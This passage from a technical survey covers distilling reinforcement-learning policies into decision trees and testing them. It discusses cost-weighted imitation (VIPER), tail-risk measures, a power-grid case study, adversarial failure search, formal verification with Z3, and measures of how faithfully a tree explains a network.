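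For larger systems, the engineer has to estimate the effect of a disagreement. One way is to copy the simulator at a state where the teacher and the tree disagree, take the teacher's action in one copy and the tree's in the other, let the same policy finish both runs, and average the difference in outcome over many repetitions. The estimate has a margin of error, and the engineer can only test disagreements that the simulations have reached.

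### Fitting a tree to costs

If disagreements differ so much in cost, a small tree should spend its few leaves on the expensive ones. VIPER does this by giving each state a weight equal to the most that a wrong action could lose there, according to the teacher's action values:

$$w(s) = V^\pi(s) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The procedure otherwise follows DAgger. Before each fit, VIPER samples a new training set from the accumulated record, choosing each state with probability proportional to $w(s)$, then fits a CART tree to it. Suppose the grid record contains 9,980 ordinary states with a weight of 0.1 and 20 emergencies with a weight of 50. The total weights are 998 and 1,000, so emergencies make up about half of the new training set instead of 0.2%, though they are repeats of the same 20 states.

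The weights also improve the theoretical guarantee. DAgger's bound contains a factor $u$, the largest loss that one wrong action can cause, which may be as large as the length of the run. Bastani and colleagues prove a bound without that factor for a general version of their method, because the training error already weights each mistake by the loss it could cause. The loss of a student that is accurate in the critical states therefore grows in proportion to the length of the run, not its square. As with DAgger, the proof does not strictly cover trees fitted with CART.

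They tested the weights on the Atari game Pong, using seven measurements of the ball and paddle. The teacher was a network that estimates action values and wins every game 21–0. For several scores they looked for the smallest tree that could reach them:

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with unweighted DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

At a perfect score, the weighted tree is about a tenth the size of the unweighted one, which makes it much quicker to verify. Few people would read a tree with 769 nodes, but one with 127 nodes that scores 20 is more manageable. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) likewise describes VIPER's trees as much smaller than DAgger's, though still not the best available trade-off between size and performance.

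*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence from about 40,000 distilled policies, including trees, linear models and small networks. The weighted method did best on four Atari games with object positions as inputs, but the students still did worse than their teachers on average. The researchers did not try the method on simulated robots, whose actions are continuous.

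Many teachers have no action values to take weights from. PPO, a common training method, produces action probabilities and an estimate of $V$, but no $Q$. For such teachers, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability in place of its value. The weight then depends on how low a probability the network gives its least likely action, which may have little to do with how much harm that action would do. An action with a probability of 0.1% gives a weight of about 6.9 whether it would cause a blackout or just waste a switching operation. The grid teacher of Dmitruka and Freivalds is also a PPO network. They keep only states with a line above 85% of its limit, which in effect weights states crudely by potential harm, with a weight of one above the threshold and zero below it. This rule needs no values from the network.

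### The cost of each wrong action

Even with perfect action values, $w(s)$ is only an upper limit on the reward lost through a disagreement. In the row of positions, if the agent can choose only among the moves available at each position, the weight is correctly 30 at position −8, 0.5 at position 8 and zero in between. But the problem as Bastani and colleagues define it also lets the agent attempt an unavailable move, such as "down" at position 0, which ends the run with nothing. When those attempts are counted, every position from −8 to 8 has a weight of 30. The always-left student then scores better on weighted disagreement, as it does on plain agreement. The gap between the best and worst actions has the same weakness, and would mark nearly every state of a large power grid as critical.

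Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, avoid this by pricing each wrong action separately. They look for the tree $T$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{s} \left(-A^\pi(s, T(s)) + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[T(s) \neq \pi(s)]\right)$$

over the states in the teacher's record. The advantage term comes from the performance-difference identity, and $\alpha$ adds a fixed penalty for any disagreement.

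The choice between the two methods can change a leaf's action. Suppose a leaf holds 100 overloads that the tree cannot tell apart. The teacher splits the busbars at substation 5 in 60 of them and at substation 7 in the other 40, and the wrong split loses 50. Paying a power station to cut its output loses 1 each time. VIPER gives every state the same weight, so the leaf takes the majority action, the split at substation 5, and loses 2,000 in total. With a small $\alpha$, the method of Li and colleagues chooses the power station and loses 100. This is much better if the tree will run the grid, but it is wrong as an explanation of the teacher, which never takes that action in any of the 100 states.

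The penalty is there because the advantage term alone works badly in small trees. The identity calls for the student's visitation, but the record contains the teacher's, and the two are close only if the tree already behaves much like the teacher. Li and colleagues also found that fitting advantages takes a larger tree than fitting actions. On the task of balancing a pole, where the best possible return is 200, trees fitted only to the teacher's runs earned:

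| Size limit (nodes) | Plain imitation | VIPER's weights | Advantage only | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175.7 | 171.7 | 17.8 | 175.7 |
| 7 | 167.8 | 181.2 | 112.5 | 194.0 |
| 31 | 190.0 | 168.6 | 199.2 | 194.7 |

Across three tasks and six tree sizes, one of their four versions had the highest return in 15 of 18 comparisons. Entering four versions and choosing $\alpha$ by the resulting return gave them an advantage. In Pong, their trees scored about as well as VIPER's but visited states much more like the teacher's. The distance from the teacher's state distribution was 0.087 for their trees and 0.345 for VIPER's. That similarity would matter to someone who wants to explain the teacher.

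When actions are continuous, the relevant mistakes are usually small ones. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, argue that a measure computed over all possible actions, such as the gap between the best and the average, may not show where such mistakes do harm. They define a state's criticality as the greatest harm that a small change to the expert's action can do:

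$$C(s) = \max_{|\delta| \leq \epsilon} \bar{Q}(s, \pi_E(s) + \delta) - \bar{Q}(s, \pi_E(s))$$

Here $\pi_E(s)$ is the expert's action, $\delta$ is the change, $\epsilon$ is now the largest change allowed, and $\bar{Q}$ is higher when failure is more likely. This is estimated by training an adversary to nudge the robot's actions so that it fails. When a robot arm picks up a hammer, criticality peaks just before the grasp, as the gripper lines up with the handle. Measures based on ordinary action values missed that moment.

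Weighting the training data by criticality raised average success on four simulated tasks from 48.5% to 61.5%. Weighting it by Huang and colleagues' measure, the gap between the best and the average action, gave 46.0%. Criticality weighting did not improve peg insertion, where the robot was already accurate in the critical states. The students were neural networks, so the result only suggests what might happen with trees. It still seems relevant to a tree with one fixed force per leaf, because such a tree makes small errors almost everywhere and its training has to account for where they matter.

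Weighting moves a tree's errors to states where they do less harm, but it doesn't give the tree more capacity, so a tree that is far too small will still make harmful errors. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that VIPER and similar methods produce trees that perform poorly when a tree cannot approximate the teacher well.

### Catastrophes that barely count

All these sums multiply cost by frequency, so a sufficiently rare state drops out however bad it is. Suppose a tree fails in one kind of emergency that occurs once in ten years, or about once in a million steps, and each failure gives up 100 points of return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its contribution to the loss is

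$$100 \times 0.000001 \times 100 = 0.01$$

A tree that loses a thousandth of a point in every tenth state can have the same expected return as one that makes a rare but large error, though few grid operators would consider them equally good. Garrido-Merchán acknowledges that the disagreement rate has the same limitation. His exact advantages reveal a rare state with a large loss, but that state is no longer visible in the weighted sum.

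Discounting also limits how much a catastrophe can count. At five minutes a step and $\gamma = 0.99$, a blackout that lasts one day counts about 94% as much as one that never ends. The engineer can make blackouts count for more by giving them a larger negative reward, but someone must then decide how many small inefficiencies a blackout is worth. Alternatively, the engineer can score each run 1 if it ends in a failure and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The same identity then gives the difference in failure probability, and nobody has to weigh blackouts against inefficiencies.

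Tail measures look at the worst runs instead of the average one. The commonest is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a chosen share $\beta$ of runs, it is the mean cost of the worst $\beta$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta = \mathbb{E}\left[C \mid C \geq q_\beta\right]$$

where $C$ is the cost of a run and $q_\beta$ is the cost that only a share $\beta$ of runs reach or exceed. Here are three trees with the same average extra cost:

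| Extra cost of running the tree | Average | Worst 5% of runs | Worst 0.01% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 in 1% of runs | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 10,000 in 0.01% of runs | 1 | 20 | 10,000 |

Looking at the worst 5% of runs separates the tree with the steady cost from the two risky trees, but not the two risky trees from each other. Any share below 1% would separate them, but the full cost of 10,000 appears only when $\beta$ is no larger than the probability of the catastrophe. If that probability is 0.01%, only one run in 10,000 is relevant, so the engineer again needs simulations that produce emergencies on purpose.

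Imitation can make the tail worse even when average performance looks fine. *RAIL* (2017) examined GAIL, a method that trains a student network until a second network cannot tell its behavior from the expert's. On most of the control tasks tested, the students had expensive runs more often than the experts did, and a much higher CVaR. Adding CVaR to the training objective reduced it. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) turns the tail into a requirement, asking for the student with the lowest expected cost among those whose CVaR is no worse than the expert's:

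$$\min_{\hat{\pi}} \; \mathbb{E}[C_{\hat{\pi}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CVaR}_\beta(C_{\hat{\pi}}) \leq \text{CVaR}_\beta(C_\pi)$$

Imitation that considers only average cost cannot guarantee this. Both studies trained networks, but a distilled tree is probably at least as prone to a heavy tail of costly runs, because trees often go wrong in rare states. The requirement makes most sense for a tree that will replace its teacher, because if the network stays in control, the tree's own runs never happen.

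A worst-case measure ignores frequency and is based only on the most harmful disagreement, the $A_{\max}$ of the earlier bound. It applies to both uses, since it also identifies the decision about which the tree would most seriously mislead a reader. Among the three invented grid trees, the one that misses severe overloads in only 0.01% of states has a loss of 0.42, but its worst disagreement is 40, the same as for the tree that misses them in 1% of states. However, a single far-fetched state can determine the measure, possibly because its value was estimated badly. Sampling also gives only a lower bound, because a worse disagreement may lie in an untested state.

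The engineer can list the disagreements with frequency and cost in separate columns and sort them by cost, instead of choosing one of these numbers. A disagreement that causes a blackout once a decade then appears at the top of the list, and people can decide whether that frequency is acceptable.

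## Testing a distilled policy that will run the system

An engineer who plans to replace the network with a tree has to test the tree while it controls the system. The important measures are the return it earns, how often it fails, and how close it comes to failing in the runs that end well.

### Putting the tree in control

Scores on recorded states are a poor substitute for such runs. Jia (2026), in *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, compressed a robot-arm control network from twelve layers to eight. On recorded data, the smaller network predicted the direction of movement as well as the original did, and gripper actions with 99.6% of the original's accuracy. Jia then had both networks put an eggplant into a basket in a simulator. The original succeeded in 40 of 72 attempts and the compressed network in none. In 24 attempts that Jia examined more closely, the compressed network grasped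 the eggplant 11 times but never got it to the basket. Further training on recorded data did not help, but replacing half of the training data with the original network's runs in that simulator did. The repaired network succeeded in 18 of 36 attempts, compared with 17 for the original.

This is a single case, and the student was a network rather than a tree. Still, 24 runs in the simulator were enough to find a failure that did not show up in 600 recorded trajectories.

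Because return is an average and can hide rare failures, the engineer should also count the failures in such runs and divide by the running time. A third measure is the safety margin, which for a power grid could be

$$m = \min_t \left(1 - \max_\ell \rho_\ell(t)\right)$$

where $\rho_\ell(t)$ is the loading of line $\ell$ at step $t$ as a fraction of its limit. A margin of 0.05 means that no line ever went above 95%, and a negative margin means that at least one line was overloaded at some point. A run can have a high return and a negative margin, because grids tolerate short overloads.

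### A tree that outlasted its teacher

These measures can diverge, as they did in the June 2026 power-grid study by Dmitruka and Freivalds. Their simulated grid has 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads, and the controller can choose among 219 switching actions. They trained the teacher network for 200,000 steps, skipping calm periods and rewarding survival and spare line capacity. For distillation, they recorded only states with a line above 85% of its limit, and for each one they sampled three actions from the network's action probabilities.

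They fitted two students to this record, a single tree and a random forest. The tree was limited to 100 leaves and grew 18 levels deep. The forest combined the decisions of 100 larger trees, with 190,628 nodes in total. The tree chose the network's most probable action in 78.3% of test states and one of its three most probable actions in 99.9%. The forest chose the most probable action in only 63.3%.

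Then each controller ran the grid for 100 new episodes of up to three weeks, and so did a controller that never acts. The last column below divides the simulated running time by the number of episodes that ended early:

| Controller | Episodes completed | Mean reward | Running time per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 3 | 1,821 | 6 days |
| Network | 37 | 4,530 | 21 days |
| Tree | 59 | 5,584 | 40 days |
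| Forest | 59 | 5,581 | 40 days |

The tree's lead over the network is unlikely to be due to luck. Even if the two sets of results were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 8 to 36 completed episodes. The agreement rate did not predict performance. The forest's agreement rate was 15 percentage points lower than the tree's, yet their total survival times differed by two steps over about 472,800 steps.

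Dmitruka and Freivalds offer several reasons why a student could beat its teacher, one of which is that the teacher was only partly trained. The entropy of its action probabilities fell from 5.35, close to a uniformly random choice among 219 actions, to 1.40, equivalent to an even choice among about four. Its value estimates explained only about 15% of the variation in returns. Such a network will often pick an inferior action by chance, whereas a tree always gives the same action for the same inputs. But randomness isn't always a handicap, since Garrido-Merchán's half-trained networks did much worse when they always took their most probable action. Running the grid network that way would show how much of the tree's advantage comes from removing the randomness.

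Another possibility is that this grid mostly needs one good switching action. The network used 149 actions in the record, but it chose action 147 about 2,700 times and action 67 about 1,540 times. These actions regroup the connections at substations 8 and 3, respectively. In the published drawing of the tree, a single leaf holds 89.6% of the samples and prescribes action 147, though the drawing shows only the top levels, so this leaf may branch further down. A useful baseline would be a rule that applies action 147 whenever a line is heavily loaded. If that rule also completed 59 episodes, the rest of the tree would add little.

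The tree also relies on different inputs than the network does. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured this by shuffling the values of one input at a time and checking how much the results changed. The network depended most on the loading of line 11. The tree depended most on which busbar a particular element was connected to, and it generally depended far more on switch positions than on loadings. This may be partly because every recorded state already had a heavily loaded line, so the tree had less need to check for one. The difference would be a fault if the tree were meant to explain the network, but if the tree replaces the network, it matters only if it leads to bad actions. That could happen when familiar switch positions occur with unfamiliar flows, for example during a heat wave. An engineer can test for this by holding the switches fixed and varying demand.

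In one episode, the tree completed all three weeks but briefly drove a line above 1.2 times its limit (a safety margin below −0.2). The simulator permits short overloads, so the run continued and the total reward stayed high, but a real line would have heated up and sagged. The study shows line loadings for only three episodes, so it is unclear how common such spikes were. Dmitruka and Freivalds call for filters that block dangerous actions, checks against possible outages, and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar states before anyone uses such a tree on a real grid.

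### What 100 episodes can show

The tree's 100 episodes add up to about four and a half years of operation and contain 41 failures, which is enough for a reasonable estimate of its overall failure rate but not of the rates of rare kinds of failure. An emergency that happens once in ten years had only about a 36% chance of occurring in that time. By the 3/n rule, a kind of failure that never occurred could still happen as often as about once every 18 months.

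Running more episodes of the same kind would not test the policy on events that the simulator never produces. These episodes did not include deliberate outages, which Dmitruka and Freivalds list as a limitation. Other researchers have added such outages to the same grid. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes an "opponent" that disconnects a randomly chosen line from a fixed list, reconnects it after a set time, and then waits before the next disconnection. Van der Sar and colleagues found that controllers trained by reinforcement learning struggle in such conditions. With the opponent switched on, the tree would probably complete fewer than 59 episodes, and the ranking of tree and network might change, since neither has learned to respond to a sudden line outage.

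### A pole that never comes to rest

A controller can also pass every test in a simulator and still be unfit for real equipment. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, published in July 2026, a tree seven levels deep replaced a network that balances a pole on a cart. The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, as its teacher had. (Fifty successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence.)

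The tree switches rapidly because its forces are fixed and can't shrink as the pole approaches upright. Suppose one leaf pushes the cart left with a force of 1 when the pole leans left, and the next leaf pushes right with the same force when the pole leans right. Near upright, both pushes are too strong. The pole tips past the threshold, the force reverses, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this *bang-bang control*. The study puts the resulting swing at about 0.5 radians to either side, but it also states that an episode fails at 0.2095 radians. If the tree completed its episodes, the swing figure must be wrong.

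The reward was 1 for every step with the pole up, so jerky control did not lower the tree's score. On a real cart, each reversal would strain the motor and gears. *DAMPER* (2026), a study of smoother control, lists several effects of rapid changes, including wasted energy, worn actuators and the amplification of physical effects that the model leaves out. This amplification can make jerky control a safety problem as well as a maintenance problem. For example, a simulated motor may reverse instantly, but a real one takes time, and the pole falls further during that delay than it did in the tests.

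Frequent switching is also a problem in heating and cooling systems. In *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) point out that each start takes more power than steady running and that components survive a limited number of switching cycles. They trained a controller with a penalty for abrupt changes, which reduced switching by 60%. On a power grid, a circuit breaker that withstands 20,000 operations would reach that limit in 69 days if a decision tree switched it every five minutes.

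Making a robot's motion smoother can lower the reward it earns. On a simulated running robot, the strongest penalty that Ahmed and colleagues tried made the motion 79% less jerky but lowered the average reward from 1,052 to 725. They call such reductions modest, but this one was almost a third.

For the pole, the pendulum study suggests passing the tree's output through a low-pass filter, which blends each new force with earlier ones. A simple version is

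$$u_t = \beta\,u_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the tree's force and $u_t$ the force applied to the cart. With $\beta = 0.8$, a switch from +1 to −1 changes the applied force only to 0.6 at first, and the force doesn't actually reverse until the fourth step. Meanwhile, the pole keeps tipping. The filter could therefore cause the falls that the tree avoided without it, and the engineer would have to repeat all the tests with the filter in place.

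Bastani and colleagues had a related problem with VIPER. Their tree for balancing a pole got a perfect score, which required only that the pole not fall. But neither the tree nor its teacher network was stable, meaning that neither was sure to bring the pole to rest. To get a stable tree, they replaced the teacher with a controller from classical control theory and gave the tree's leaves linear functions so that the force could shrink near upright. They then proved, for an approximate model of the physics, that the pole settles from any state in which every measurement is within 0.03 of its target.

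### Searching for failures

Random testing finds failures more slowly as a controller improves. The robot in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), for example, fails about once in 2,800 runs.

An adversarial search deliberately looks for failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests two such methods on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and errors in the truck's sensors shift that vehicle's apparent position. With random errors, a simple driver model collided in 40% of runs, but the commercial software had no collisions in 2,000 runs.

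The first method, adaptive stress testing, trains a second controller to choose the sensor errors. Its reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} \log p(a_t) & \text{for an error } a_t \text{ at each step} \\ -\alpha - c\,d_{\min} & \text{at the end of a run without a collision} \\ 0 & \text{at a collision} \end{cases}$$

Here $p(a_t)$ is how likely the error is under an assumed model of the sensors, and $d_{\min}$ is the closest the vehicles came to each other. The constants $\alpha$ and $c$ set the penalties for failing to cause a collision and for keeping the vehicles far apart. The adversary therefore learns to cause collisions with errors that are as plausible as possible. After 1,000 training runs, it caused a collision in almost 95% of 300 test runs.

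The second method trains a generator of sensor errors and repeatedly refits it to the errors that brought the vehicles closest together. It produced nine collisions in 300 runs, also after 1,000 training runs. That was fewer than adaptive stress testing produced, but the collisions were more varied and resulted from more likely errors. Adaptive stress testing tended to find the same kind of collision repeatedly.

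Neither percentage is a failure rate for normal driving. Under the assumed sensor errors, the 2,000 random runs, none of which failed, put that rate below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. The searches show what those rare failures look like. Their results depend on the error model, which Warner and colleagues based on a limit for acceptable sensor performance, not on measurements. A search over position errors also will not find failures with other causes, such as a burst tire.

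For a tree that runs a grid, the adversary could choose which lines fail and when demand surges, with a reward for blackouts and a penalty for improbable combinations. To turn the resulting failures into an estimate of their frequency, the engineer can use importance sampling, at the risk that a few huge weights dominate the result. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) limits this risk by drawing some of the starting states from the ordinary distribution. If a share $\alpha$ comes from the ordinary distribution $d$ and the rest from a distribution $h$ that favors failures, then

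$$\frac{d(s)}{\alpha\,d(s) + (1-\alpha)\,h(s)} \leq \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, no starting state can have a weight above 10.

A search may also waste effort on failures that no longer exist. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model to predict where a controller will fail. It warns that failures recorded during training may be out of date, so it reruns each candidate failure with the finished controller. Distillation requires the same precaution, and the cases where the network failed have to be rerun with the tree.

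### Where disagreements help

The network is still useful during testing, because engineers can check the states in which it and the tree choose different actions. In those states, at least one of them may be making a mistake. Software engineers call this comparison differential testing. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how testers apply it to neural networks by running several on the same input and flagging the inputs on which their decisions differ.

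The method in *I Don't Think So* could supply starting states for longer tests. One controller chooses the actions, and wherever the other would act differently, the program also simulates the other taking over for a while. The two then swap roles, because each controller reaches states that the other avoids.

The network can also help classify the tree's failures. If the tree fails from some starting state and the network doesn't, the failure was avoidable and the tree needs repair. If both fail, either they share a defect or no controller could have succeeded. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that strong policies for the game Space Invaders kept failing the same test cases, and suggests that many of those cases may be unsolvable. Similarly, Dmitruka and Freivalds had one episode on the grid in which all four controllers failed at around the same time.

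When both the tree and the network fail an episode, a controller that simulates candidate actions before choosing one might show whether the episode was solvable. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes such a controller, which completed 189 of 208 scenarios in a 2026 grid competition. If it completes the episode using only actions available to the tree, the episode was solvable. But its simulations ignore unannounced outages, so it may fail where a better controller would succeed.

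Testing only the states where the tree and the network disagree will miss any mistake the tree copied from the network, such as the one with line C, so some tests have to cover states where they agree.

### A losing start in toy Pong

When the tree is small and the system is simple, a proof can sometimes cover every state, which simulation cannot do. Bastani and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy version of Pong. A ball bounces around a box 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player loses if the ball reaches the bottom without hitting the paddle. Five numbers describe the state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. A network learned the game, and VIPER extracted a 31-node tree from it. In tests, both achieved the maximum score of 250 steps.

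To prove that the tree never loses, they did not have to follow the game forever. Let $Y_0$ be all the states in which the ball is in the upper half of the box and moving down, with a vertical speed between 1 and 2. It is enough to show that

$$\text{for every } s_0 \in Y_0 \text{ there is a } t \leq 40 \text{ with } v_y(s_t) > 0$$

where $v_y$ is the ball's vertical speed, positive when it moves up. Forty steps give the slowest ball time to travel the height of the box twice. If the ball is moving up again, the paddle must have hit it. It then rises to the top, bounces, and comes down through the upper half, where the same statement applies once more.

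They gave the negation of this statement to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. Each leaf of the tree prescribes one action, and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, so every condition is a linear inequality. If Z3 proves that no starting state satisfies the conditions, the tree wins from every one of the infinitely many starting states. Otherwise, Z3 returns a starting state from which the tree loses.

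Bastani and colleagues found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, their distilled Pong policy moves the paddle back and forth and can miss the ball. The neural network does not lose from this start, so distillation introduced the defect. They could not tell whether the network loses from some other start.

They found two repairs. In the first, they identified a region of states where the tree took a clearly bad action, and added a test at the top of the tree that assigns those states a safer action. In the second, they left the tree alone and lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9, so the tree still makes its mistake but no longer loses the game because of it. On a grid, the equivalent would be installing a line with more capacity. After each repair, they ran Z3 again, and it proved in less than five seconds that no losing start remained.

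The first repair was simple because the bad action was easy to identify. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that the action responsible for a failure may come many steps before it. A car that is about to hit an obstacle may already be going too fast to stop, so changing its last action won't prevent the crash. Retraining may correct the earlier action, but it can introduce new failures elsewhere.

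Kresse and colleagues' method works backward from the predicted failure until it reaches a step at which a different action would keep the system safe. It changes the action only in the small regions of states where this is necessary, then verifies the controller again. If two repairs call for different actions in the same region, the search has to continue. They used the method on networks that convert exactly into logic circuits. Those networks assign one action to each rectangular block of states, much as a tree's leaves do, so a similar method should work for trees.

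### Proofs depend on a model

The Z3 proof applies to equations for toy Pong, in which the ball never loses speed and every bounce is perfect. Bastani and colleagues could not produce a similar proof for the Atari version because they had no equations for it. For the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, they simplified the equations to linear ones and proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, which is a fifth of a second in the usual version of the task.

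König and colleagues later showed that a tree can pass a ten-step check and still fail in a longer run. They used VIPER to extract 21 decision trees for balancing a pole and tried to verify each for 200 steps. None passed, and a search through 100 million random starts found actual runs in which 20 of them failed. The three trees with nearly perfect returns had all passed the check for ten steps.

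Their program calculates with blocks of states slightly larger than necessary, so that it never misses a state the system could reach. It can therefore prove that a block is safe, but a block it reports as unsafe may be a false alarm. False alarms were rare on the task of driving a car up a hill. When they simulated runs from the blocks that the program could not prove safe, they found a real failure in 98.6% of those blocks.

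Even a complete proof can fail to hold on a real machine. *Case Study* (2019) verified several neural controllers for an autonomous racing car and then tested them on the track. The proofs were valid, but they assumed better distance measurements than the car got from its lasers, whose beams can be deflected by reflective surfaces. With those surfaces covered, the controllers drove safely only about 90% of the time, and the remaining crashes came from laser faults that the researchers could not eliminate. There were more crashes with the surfaces uncovered.

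An engineer can allow for some error in the model. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) starts from a simulator and a few measurements of the real system, and widens the calculated set of reachable states to cover the difference between them. If the widened set still avoids every obstacle, the plan is safe on the real system. However, the engineer has to estimate in advance how quickly the model's error can change from one state to another, and the guarantee fails if that estimate is too low. For a power grid, the model also needs a list of possible outages, and the proof covers only the outages on that list.

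## Testing a distilled policy that explains a running network

When a tree only explains a network that still controls the system, the tree's own return is irrelevant. Bewley calls such a tree a "scientific instrument" for studying the network, and compares deploying it as a controller to putting sports analytics software on the field in a soccer match. The right measure is the tree's fidelity to the network in the states where people consult the explanation.

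### Agreement when someone asks

Suppose a decision tree agrees with the network it explains in 98% of states. An alarm sounds in one state per thousand, and in those states the two agree only 60% of the time. Operators have little reason to read explanations while the grid is calm. If they read them only during alarms, the tree's action will differ from the network's 40% of the time.

Alarms are so rare that even if the tree were wrong in every one, its overall agreement with the network would fall only from 98% to 97.94%. With five-minute steps, a year contains about 105 alarm states, and the tree would give operators the wrong answer in about 42 of them.

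To measure what they experience, the engineer can weight each state by the chance $c(s)$ that someone consults the explanation there:

$$F_{\text{consult}} = \frac{\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,c(s)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)]}{\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,c(s)}$$

As before, $d_\pi$ is the network's visitation distribution. If operators ask questions in every alarm and in one of every thousand calm states, about half of their questions come during alarms, and $F_{\text{consult}}$ is 79%.

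Before the explanation goes into service, the engineer can estimate $c(s)$ by giving operators simulated shifts and recording when they ask for an explanation. Afterward, a log of real requests gives a better estimate. People probably also ask when the network does something unexpected. A small tree mostly captures the network's usual behavior, so it may well be wrong in those states.

### Comparing the two actions at run time

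A running network's action is available at every step, so a program can run the distilled tree on the same state and show the tree's reasons only if the two actions match. This takes just a few extra comparisons. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in a system that turns a tree's path into an explanation in plain English. Its trees matched the agents they imitated in 75% to 100% of states, so the weakest tree would leave about a quarter of states unexplained.

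In the alarm example, the check replaces the 40% of answers that are wrong with no answer, which is much safer but leaves operators without an explanation in two alarms out of five. The program should display a message that the tree and the network disagree, since a blank panel could look like a display fault. A disagreement might also be a reason to change controllers, but that is a separate decision. If the network samples its actions, the program has to compare the tree's action with the one the network actually took.

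The check cannot help someone who studies the tree in advance, for example during training, because the network has not yet acted. It also cannot detect when the tree gives the right action for the wrong reason.

Suppose the state includes the time of day, and line A overloads every evening after 18:00. The network splits the busbars when line A is above 93% of its limit, whereas the tree splits them after 18:00. They choose the same action in every recorded state. One evening the check passes, and an operator reads that the controller split the busbars because of the time. The operator could have avoided the split by paying a power station to reduce the load on line A, but the explanation doesn't show this.

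Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that even perfect fidelity does not rule out this problem. In their proof, two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. The model outputs "yes" when $x_2 \geq 0$ and the explanation outputs "yes" when $x_1 \geq 0$, so they always agree even though they use different inputs. If $x_2$ is something the model should not use, the explanation does not reveal that the model uses it.

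### Actions, reasons and counterfactuals

An explanation can be faithful in three respects. Fidelity of action means that both policies choose the same action. Fidelity of reasons means that the network's action depends on the inputs that the tree's path tests and not on others. Counterfactual fidelity means that both policies change their action under the same change of state. Here are the two policies from the example with the clock:

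| State | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 18:30, line A at 96% | splits the busbars | splits the busbars |
| 18:30, line A at 70% | does nothing | splits the busbars |
| 12:00, line A at 96% | splits the busbars | does nothing |

The engineer can test whether the distilled policy acts as the network does by measuring how often the two choose the same action in the states people ask about. Only the top row occurs in the record, so the tree passes this test.

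To test its reasons, the engineer keeps the inputs on the tree's path fixed, replaces the others with values from other recorded states, and counts how often the network keeps its action:

$$R(s) = \Pr\left[\pi(s') = \pi(s) \mid s' \text{ matches } s \text{ on every input the path tests}\right]$$

With the time fixed at 18:30 and line loadings taken from the whole day, the network often stops splitting the busbars, as in the middle row. A low $R(s)$ means that the network uses something the path leaves out. But mixing inputs from different states can produce physically impossible combinations, and the network's response to those may mean little. Changing demand in the simulator and letting it recalculate the flows avoids this.

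A rougher test compares which inputs each policy relies on overall, using the shuffling method described earlier for the grid tree.

For counterfactuals, the engineer changes an input on the path just enough to alter the tree's action, then runs the network on the changed state. Moving the clock to noon alters the tree's action but not the network's, as in the bottom row. Most random changes alter neither action, so the score should count only those that alter at least one:

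$$F_{\text{cf}} = \frac{\text{changes that alter both actions}}{\text{changes that alter at least one}}$$

Suppose that out of 1,000 changes, 20 alter the tree's action and 20 alter the network's, including 5 that alter both. The policies respond alike to 970 changes, or 97%, but $F_{\text{cf}}$ is only 14%, because just 5 of the 35 changes that alter either action alter both. A stricter version also requires both policies to switch to the same new action.

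Counterfactuals should have their own test because people use explanations to decide what to change. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) describes a method that produces rules for reversing a model's decision with as small a change as possible. Each rule is a prediction about the model, so a program can check it before showing it. Checking the rules for a path with four conditions takes about four extra runs of the network.

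A network's behavior may not reveal its reasons. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to drive a simulated taxi, using the same examples but different random starting weights. They then used a program that checks every state a controller can reach, and found that 82 of the networks behaved identically while completing five jobs. But these networks differed in how strongly they responded to each input. A tree fitted to recorded runs would be the same for all 82, so it could not correctly explain why each one acts as it does.

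The published rankings differ fairly little, mostly by swaps between neighboring ranks, and they cover all states, including some that the taxi never reaches. But when Gross and colleagues gave five of these networks longer tasks, the probability of completing seven jobs was 100% for one network, 94% for another, 18% for a third, and zero for the other two. Using a single tree to explain all five would not have revealed these differences.

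### Different trees from the same agent

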